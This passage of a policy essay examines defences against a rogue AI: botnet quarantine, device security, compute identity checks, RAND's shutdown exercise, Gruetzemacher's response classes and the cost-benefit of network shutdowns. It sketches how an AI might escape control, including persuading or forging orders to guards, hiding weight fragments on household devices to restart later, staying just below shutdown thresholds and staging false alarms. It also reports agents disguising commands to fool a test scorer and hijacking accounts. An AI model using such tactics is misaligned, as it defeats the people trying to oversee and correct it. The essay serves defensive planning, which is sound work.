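A Dutch field study suggests that many owners ignore warnings unless they lose their connection. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) worked with a medium-sized internet provider to study 220 customers with Mirai infections, partly through a randomised trial. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", which blocked most of the internet and showed them a page explaining how to clean their devices. It sent others only an email, and told a control group nothing.

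Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed the infection. The emails had no measurable effect. In the control group and two other networks where nobody warned the customers, between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared anyway, perhaps because restarting a device removes Mirai. Quarantine therefore left 8% of customers infected instead of 26% to 42%, a reduction of roughly 70% to 80%.

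Reinfection was also rarer than expected. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned their devices had them reinfected with Mirai in the next five months, although the researchers' own test devices were reinfected within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference. Some customers had tried to remove the malware from a camera by running antivirus software on their computer.

This is strong evidence that quarantine can clean up a botnet, but quarantine would be too slow to stop a fast worm. Early in WannaCry's spread, each infected computer infected another about every 1.7 hours. To stop the growth, providers would have had to isolate infected computers within 1.7 hours on average, which would have required automatic detection. Mirai was easy to detect because infected devices constantly searched for other devices to infect. An AI that used a router only to relay a few messages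 would be much harder to detect.

Providers also have little reason to quarantine infected devices, because they have to pay staff to answer calls from angry customers while most of the benefit goes to the botnet's victims elsewhere. A law could require quarantine, but emergency calls and medical alarms would need to keep working.

The evidence for password bans is much weaker. Nobody appears to have measured whether Britain's ban reduced infections, and comparing it with other countries would be difficult because manufacturers often sell the same device everywhere. The indirect evidence is good, since about 60 factory logins were enough to build Mirai. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that in the first half of 2023, nearly 98% of password-guessing attempts on decoy devices run by the security company Kaspersky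 targeted Telnet, an old, unencrypted way to log in remotely. Switching off Telnet might therefore be as useful as changing the password.

### Finding flaws before an attacker does

AI can help defenders find flaws. In August 2025, seven teams in a US government competition found 54 flaws in a target system in four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine developers running such tools on every program before its release. Customers might also use AI to repair products without waiting for the manufacturer, including devices that no longer get updates. But a customer's repair might break the product, and it is unclear who would be liable. The three also warn that AI could increase attackers' advantage, because defenders can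 no longer count on having time to patch a flaw after it becomes known.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders more time. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it limited access to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their software under Project Glasswing. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, or longer if the safeguards work well. Several of GovAI's respondents doubted that even four months would be enough.

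The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This is discouraging for Glasswing because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. A working exploit can still help defenders by showing which flaws are urgent.

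Glasswing also depends on someone writing and distributing the fixes. A large software company can do this within days, but a camera whose manufacturer has gone out of business will stay vulnerable even if the AI finds its flaws.

### Safeguards based on physics and mathematics

A much more capable AI might find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), by Vermeer and his RAND colleague Heitzenrater, looks for defences that would hold however intelligent the attacker was. They hypothesise that such safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence has to obey physics and mathematics. For example, it cannot send a signal through a cable that does not exist, and it cannot try every possible 256-bit encryption key, because that would take any realistic computer far longer than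 the age of the universe.

Gruetzemacher, who builds on this work, explains that designers would close off the reliable ways in, so that an AI had to depend on methods that might fail or expose it. Persuading people is the main example. If an AI needs five guards to approve a request and has an independent 50% chance of persuading each one, it will succeed about 3% of the time, or about 0.1% with ten guards. Each failure could also raise the alarm. But with a 90% chance of persuading each guard, it would get past five of them 59% of the time. A forged order from the guards' boss might also fool all of them at once, making the extra guards nearly useless.

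The same approach could protect machinery. A mechanical valve can release dangerous pressure whatever the control software does. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous machines should contain hardware that will not operate without a cryptographically signed authorisation. He argues that enough of these measures could make an otherwise irreversible loss of control reversible, though at very high cost.

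However, human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive that somebody carried in. People can also defeat a shielded room or encryption, if an AI persuades somebody to open the door or if somebody gives away the key. Limiting how much data can leave a building may not help much, because a set of orders can be very short. The calculation about keys assumes that the attacker has to guess, but mathematicians have not proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut, and AI is improving quickly at mathematics.

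The work would also be enormous. An AI might do serious harm through weapons, drinking water, food production or self-driving cars, and people would have to protect all of them in advance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that experts would have to re-evaluate the safeguards repeatedly. That could take years, while AI might advance dangerously in months. No list of safeguards would cover an attack based on science that nobody had foreseen.

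If such safeguards worked, however, they would work against any AI, no matter who built it. This is a big advantage over measures that rely on developers, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The approach looks most realistic for a small number of very dangerous systems. A nuclear power station can afford several guards and mechanical controls, but the manufacturer of a cheap camera can't provide either.

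### Identity checks on people who rent compute

A rogue AI would not need to break into devices if it could rent servers. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to do this for foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The rule does not appear to have taken effect.

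To stop a rogue AI, the checks would have to cover small rentals. Even the largest open models need only a few servers to run, so a rule that covered only customers training a new model would miss rentals of that size. Checking every small rental would burden students and small businesses and give companies and governments a lot of personal information. Limiting the checks to powerful AI chips would avoid most of this, because ordinary websites don't need those chips.

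An AI could still use a stolen identity, pay a person to rent the servers, or find a provider in a country without checks. It could also take over an existing customer's account, as the agents in the July break-in did using credentials they had found online. Providers should therefore check customers not only when they open an account but also when the account's behaviour changes sharply, for example when a small shop that has only hosted a website suddenly rents dozens of AI chips. Even an imperfect check would give investigators a name and a payment to trace, and would make it slower and riskier for an AI to get hardware legally.

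### Whether the effort is worthwhile

The best argument for better device security is that little of the money would be wasted even if no AI ever escaped. Strong passwords and prompt updates stop ordinary criminals every day, whereas emergency plans to shut down the internet are useful only in a disaster.

Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", in contrast to proposals to pause AI development. The record so far only partly supports him. Britain and the EU have passed laws, but the EU's main requirements will apply three years after the Act entered into force. The American label, which is voluntary and should have been the easiest measure to introduce, is still not in shops after more than three years. Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. This might work on an AI that weighed its chances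 carefully, but nobody can yet predict how an AI would judge its chances.

The other difficulty is that a botnet can be built from only the weakest devices. The world has very roughly 20 billion connected devices. If better rules secured 99% of them, 200 million would still be vulnerable, more than 300 times as many as Mirai controlled at its peak. Most of those would run a model poorly, however, and the remaining 1% would matter less if it consisted of light bulbs and cameras than if it included powerful computers.

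Governments that wanted to hinder a rogue AI would therefore start by securing servers and home computers with good graphics cards. Next they would deal with old routers, which an AI could use to disguise itself. People could take a decade to replace these on their own, but governments could pay for new ones. Congress has already provided about $5 billion for small American telecoms companies to replace Chinese network equipment. Ten million new home routers at $50 each would cost $500 million. Internet providers already know which customers have the oldest routers they supplied.

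## Deciding on a shutdown in a crisis

Secure devices would slow a rogue AI, but someone would still have to decide whether to shut anything off, probably before knowing what had gone wrong. RAND has rehearsed that decision with American officials, and Ross Gruetzemacher has proposed a framework for making it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Its co-author Michael Vermeer also wrote the study of last resorts against a rogue AI. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the US National Security Council,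 who advise the president. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

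The players wanted to identify the attacker first because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved quickly to stop China from exploiting the chaos around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before the AI spread further.

They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. The term is a little generous, since isolating a data centre the attacker had not entered would harm its customers without any benefit.

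In every session, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They noted that many robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need. Some suggested building physical off switches into these robots, though two groups discussed the risks to security and civil rights. Proposals for attacking the AI itself ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate any of this.

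Players disagreed most clearly about the role of civilians. Some wanted the public to help, perhaps by destroying machines the AI might use. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it.

Players also said they would lean towards more aggressive measures if they did not know whether more attacks were coming. This is worrying because officials are most uncertain at the start, when they also know least about what to target.

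The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but weak evidence of what they would do. Players had only two hours, too little time to face the consequences of a shutdown, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many favoured each option. The scenario also included confirmation that a rogue AI was responsible, which real investigators might never get. After the break-in at Hugging Face ended in July 2026, it took a week to discover whose agents had done it.

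### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much disruption they cause and by whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

| Class | Against an AI that resists | For an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, speed limits on decisions, required human approval |
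| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI compute | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controlling access to compute |
| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Cutting power and stopping factories | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting their infrastructure from each other |

In an accident, no AI is trying to escape control. For example, thousands of AI purchasing agents might react to each other so quickly that they exhaust a market's supplies before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, since the problem should stop once a breaker interrupts the agents' reactions, and people can then reset the system.

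An adversary would adapt, so he recommends deliberate escalation instead, with officials starting with limited measures and getting higher-level approval for each more drastic one. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified it was safe to lift. He considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage. A possible exception is a crisis in which people can no longer give orders. He suggests that operators who cannot reach anyone in charge might then need to shut down by default, but this would let an AI or an ordinary saboteur cause a blackout by cutting communications.

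Escalating one step at a time could also be too slow. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. Officials who spent that period on closer monitoring could lose their best chance to stop the AI, so they would need permission to skip steps.

He acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary. The July break-in looked adversarial because some agents disguised their commands, but those agents were only trying to fool a test's scorer. It would be safer to let a circuit breaker trip in either case and have responders work out the cause before resetting the breaker.

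Containment would also have to last until responders had eradicated the AI. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs in the news that containment is ending, it restarts the model with instructions the AI wrote in advance. The restarted AI could learn from its failed first attempt.

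To prevent this, he proposes that computers come back in a "safe mode" to be checked before they resume normal work. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was close to existential. The long survival of the Conficker worm suggests that it may be unrealistic to require complete eradication before restoring any service. Responders would probably have to restore some essential services on checked machines while they continued searching elsewhere.

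### Stock-market halts and reactor shutdowns

Gruetzemacher models his circuit breakers partly on stock-market halts. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

Another model is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, or scram, in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power failure also makes them drop. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to work the same way, so that an AI would disconnect itself if it damaged the switch.

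These systems rely on measurements whose meaning people agreed on in advance, such as a 7% fall in the stock market, and AI has no equivalent. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a severity scale, but at its top level corrective measures no longer work, so a circuit breaker would have to trip well before that. The institute also expects loss of control to develop gradually, which could make it hard to choose a single trigger. Companies could start with simple triggers, such as an agent creating administrator accounts or suddenly using many more machines.

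Circuit breakers can also make people act sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the rule that evening, after four trading days. An AI that knew the threshold for a shutdown might likewise rush to act before reaching it, or stay just below it.

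A successful shutdown can leave other dangers behind. At Fukushima in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, and the reactors melted down after the tsunami disabled the power for cooling. If an AI were running a chemical plant, operators would need a way to keep the plant safe after switching the AI off.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

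Gruetzemacher suggests allowing each class of response once the damage is roughly as large as the damage the response would do. This discourages overreaction, but a shutdown can only prevent future damage, and a fast-spreading AI might do very little damage until it was too late to stop it.

A shutdown is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost, *C*. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm it would do, and *e* the share of that harm that a shutdown would prevent. The expected harm prevented is then *p* × *e* × *H*, so the shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*).

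The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose closing a country's networks would cost $40 billion, a real threat would do $1 trillion of harm, and an immediate shutdown would prevent 80% of that harm. The threshold is then 40 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 5%. Suppose also that the AI spreads so fast that the preventable share halves every six hours. The last column shows the threshold if preparations, such as offline payments and patient records, halved the cost of the shutdown.

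| Delay | Harm prevented (*e*) | Threshold if *C* is $40 billion | Threshold if *C* is $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 12 hours | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 24 hours | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| 30 hours | 2.5% | Never worthwhile | 80% |

After 30 hours, the unprepared country should leave its networks on even if it is certain the threat is real. Halving the cost gives officials six more hours before they reach any given threshold.

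Officials could use some of that time to investigate. Suppose they think there is an 8% chance that the threat is real. An immediate shutdown would prevent $64 billion of expected harm at a cost of $40 billion, an expected gain of $24 billion. If a six-hour investigation could settle the question, they would shut down only if the threat was real. The shutdown would then prevent $400 billion of harm at a cost of $40 billion, a gain of $360 billion. An 8% chance of that gain is worth $28.8 billion, so waiting would be slightly better. If the investigation took 12 hours, the expected gain would fall to $12.8 billion, and they should shut down immediately. This supports the RAND players' request for a team that can analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly.

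The prepared country would gain $44 billion by shutting down immediately and $30.4 billion by waiting six hours, so it should shut down first and investigate afterwards.

Officials also need to compare a drastic shutdown with milder measures. If isolating one data centre would cost $100 million and prevent 60% of the harm, and closing the networks as well would cost another $39.9 billion and prevent a further 20%, the threshold for closing the networks would be about 20% instead of 5%. This is a good argument for Gruetzemacher's escalating steps, as long as the milder measure would work.

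### What the sum leaves out

A low threshold implies many false alarms. If officials shut down the networks every time the probability reached exactly 5%, they would be wrong 19 times out of 20. On average, 20 shutdowns would cost $800 billion and prevent $800 billion of harm. That would break even on paper, but the public would probably stop cooperating long before the twentieth shutdown.

Nobody knows how to estimate *p* well, either. The House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. In a crisis, officials could easily choose a probability that supported what they already wanted to do.

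This calculation gives little guidance when the possible harm is extinction. If *H* were a thousand times larger, the threshold for an immediate shutdown would be 0.005%, and almost any rumour would justify one. Officials would do better to ask which measure would reduce the danger most. They should also estimate how many people a shutdown might kill, since a long blackout could be a catastrophe too.

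Expecting a shutdown might also change an AI's behaviour. It could attack before it was ready, or hide until it had spread so widely that a shutdown would achieve little. It might stage false alarms to exhaust the people guarding against it. The threat of a shutdown deters an AI only if behaving well would keep it running, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that even strong defences might not deter one that expected to be replaced soon.

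Surviving copies matter too, because *e* should count only harm that the shutdown prevents permanently. If a dormant copy restarts a month later and does the same damage, the shutdown only delayed the harm.

### False alarms by officials

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. Officials planning an AI shutdown should therefore also prepare the message and steps for cancelling it.

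It is harder to say whether the government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a false alarm. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Commerce Department cited reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cyber threats. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models for cyberdefence.

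But the critics did not have all the government's evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order. Three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the Commerce Department had overreacted.

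The case shows that officials had no measured way to respond. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of leading models, and no proportionate remedies for problems it finds. With such a process, the department might have asked Anthropic to restrict hacking requests while independent experts checked the reports.

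### Who has the authority, and what they have planned

No American official has clear authority to order a general shutdown of AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security some of that authority, but Congress has not passed it. The president has uncertain powers over communications networks, and the Commerce Department has export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the June order as an unprecedented use of those controls because it targeted the mere use of a model. According to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but reporting an incident does not shut down the system involved.

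Britain has started to plan. In February 2026, a minister confirmed to Parliament that the government's register of AI risks includes loss of control (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 12 October, the AI minister told Parliament about a new specialist team or other "capability" to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it can order companies to act or only advise them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It also wants regular tests of the country's readiness that include the companies.

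China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Including AI in a general emergency plan could help because the officials who handle floods and epidemics already know how to maintain supplies of food and medicine.

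Somani and colleagues' report for RAND is more specific about what plans should contain. They recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. Developers would set rules for escalating a warning, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures they could use quickly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track compute. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, the same problem as the falling value of *e*.

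*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also preparing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. Curi found that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any as inevitable. Educating Congress might lead to better laws, but it would not help anyone find or stop the agents responsible.

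International plans could build on existing organisations. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI. This would avoid waiting for a new treaty, although financial regulators' power to close markets does not extend to data centres.

### Preparing for the shutdown itself

Governments can lower *C* by helping people get through a shutdown. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and power. He thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global disaster. He expects even a few days without computers to cause severe shortages because supply chains depend so heavily on them. Shops could practise selling essentials without electronic payments, and pharmacies could keep larger stocks and paper copies of important prescriptions.

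If a country had a 5% chance each year of ordering the $40 billion shutdown in the example, preparations that halved its cost would save an average of $1 billion a year. The same preparations would also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects smaller AI accidents to become common and argues that countries able to absorb them with little loss could eventually gain more from AI than countries that developed it first. This argument is useful for persuading governments that care more about competition than about rogue AI.

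However, officials would also be quicker to order a less damaging shutdown, so preparation would probably lead to more false alarms, even though each would do less harm. At the prepared country's threshold of 2.5%, 39 out of 40 shutdowns would be false alarms.

### Emergency powers and their abuse

The argument for giving governments standing emergency powers is that officials facing a disaster will probably act anyway, using whatever law they can find. A law written in advance could specify what evidence they need, how long an order lasts and who can overturn it.

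A government that has such a law may not use it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make sweeping emergency regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. During the pandemic, ministers relied mainly on public health law instead. A House of Lords committee later found that the government had "misrepresented" the law on several occasions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *UK Government “misrepresented” the law and eluded parliamentary oversight*. An AI shutdown law would need to prevent officials from using less restrictive laws instead, or they could avoid its safeguards in the same way.

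Officials can also use emergency powers as threats. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The June order came less than four months later. The suspicion that the order was a punishment is hard to dismiss when the government has not published its evidence, though this sequence of events does not prove it. An official who could switch off a company's main product could make an even stronger threat. Powers over networks could also threaten the press, and GBH (2025) reports that the president's existing powers could in theory allow sweeping control over the media.

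The case for standing powers is strongest for class 0 measures. Letting one official isolate a single facility for 72 hours would allow a fast response, and a mistake would do limited damage. A national network shutdown should require agreement from several people who do not all answer to the same leader, and the government should have to publish its evidence afterwards. Cutting the power to a whole region should be even harder to authorise.

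Time limits on shutdown orders protect against abuse, but an AI could hide until an order expired. Legislators could allow renewals, each requiring a new vote and fresh evidence that copies of the AI remained. Dormant copies would be hard to find, so legislators would sometimes have to choose between ending a shutdown too early and extending it on suspicion.
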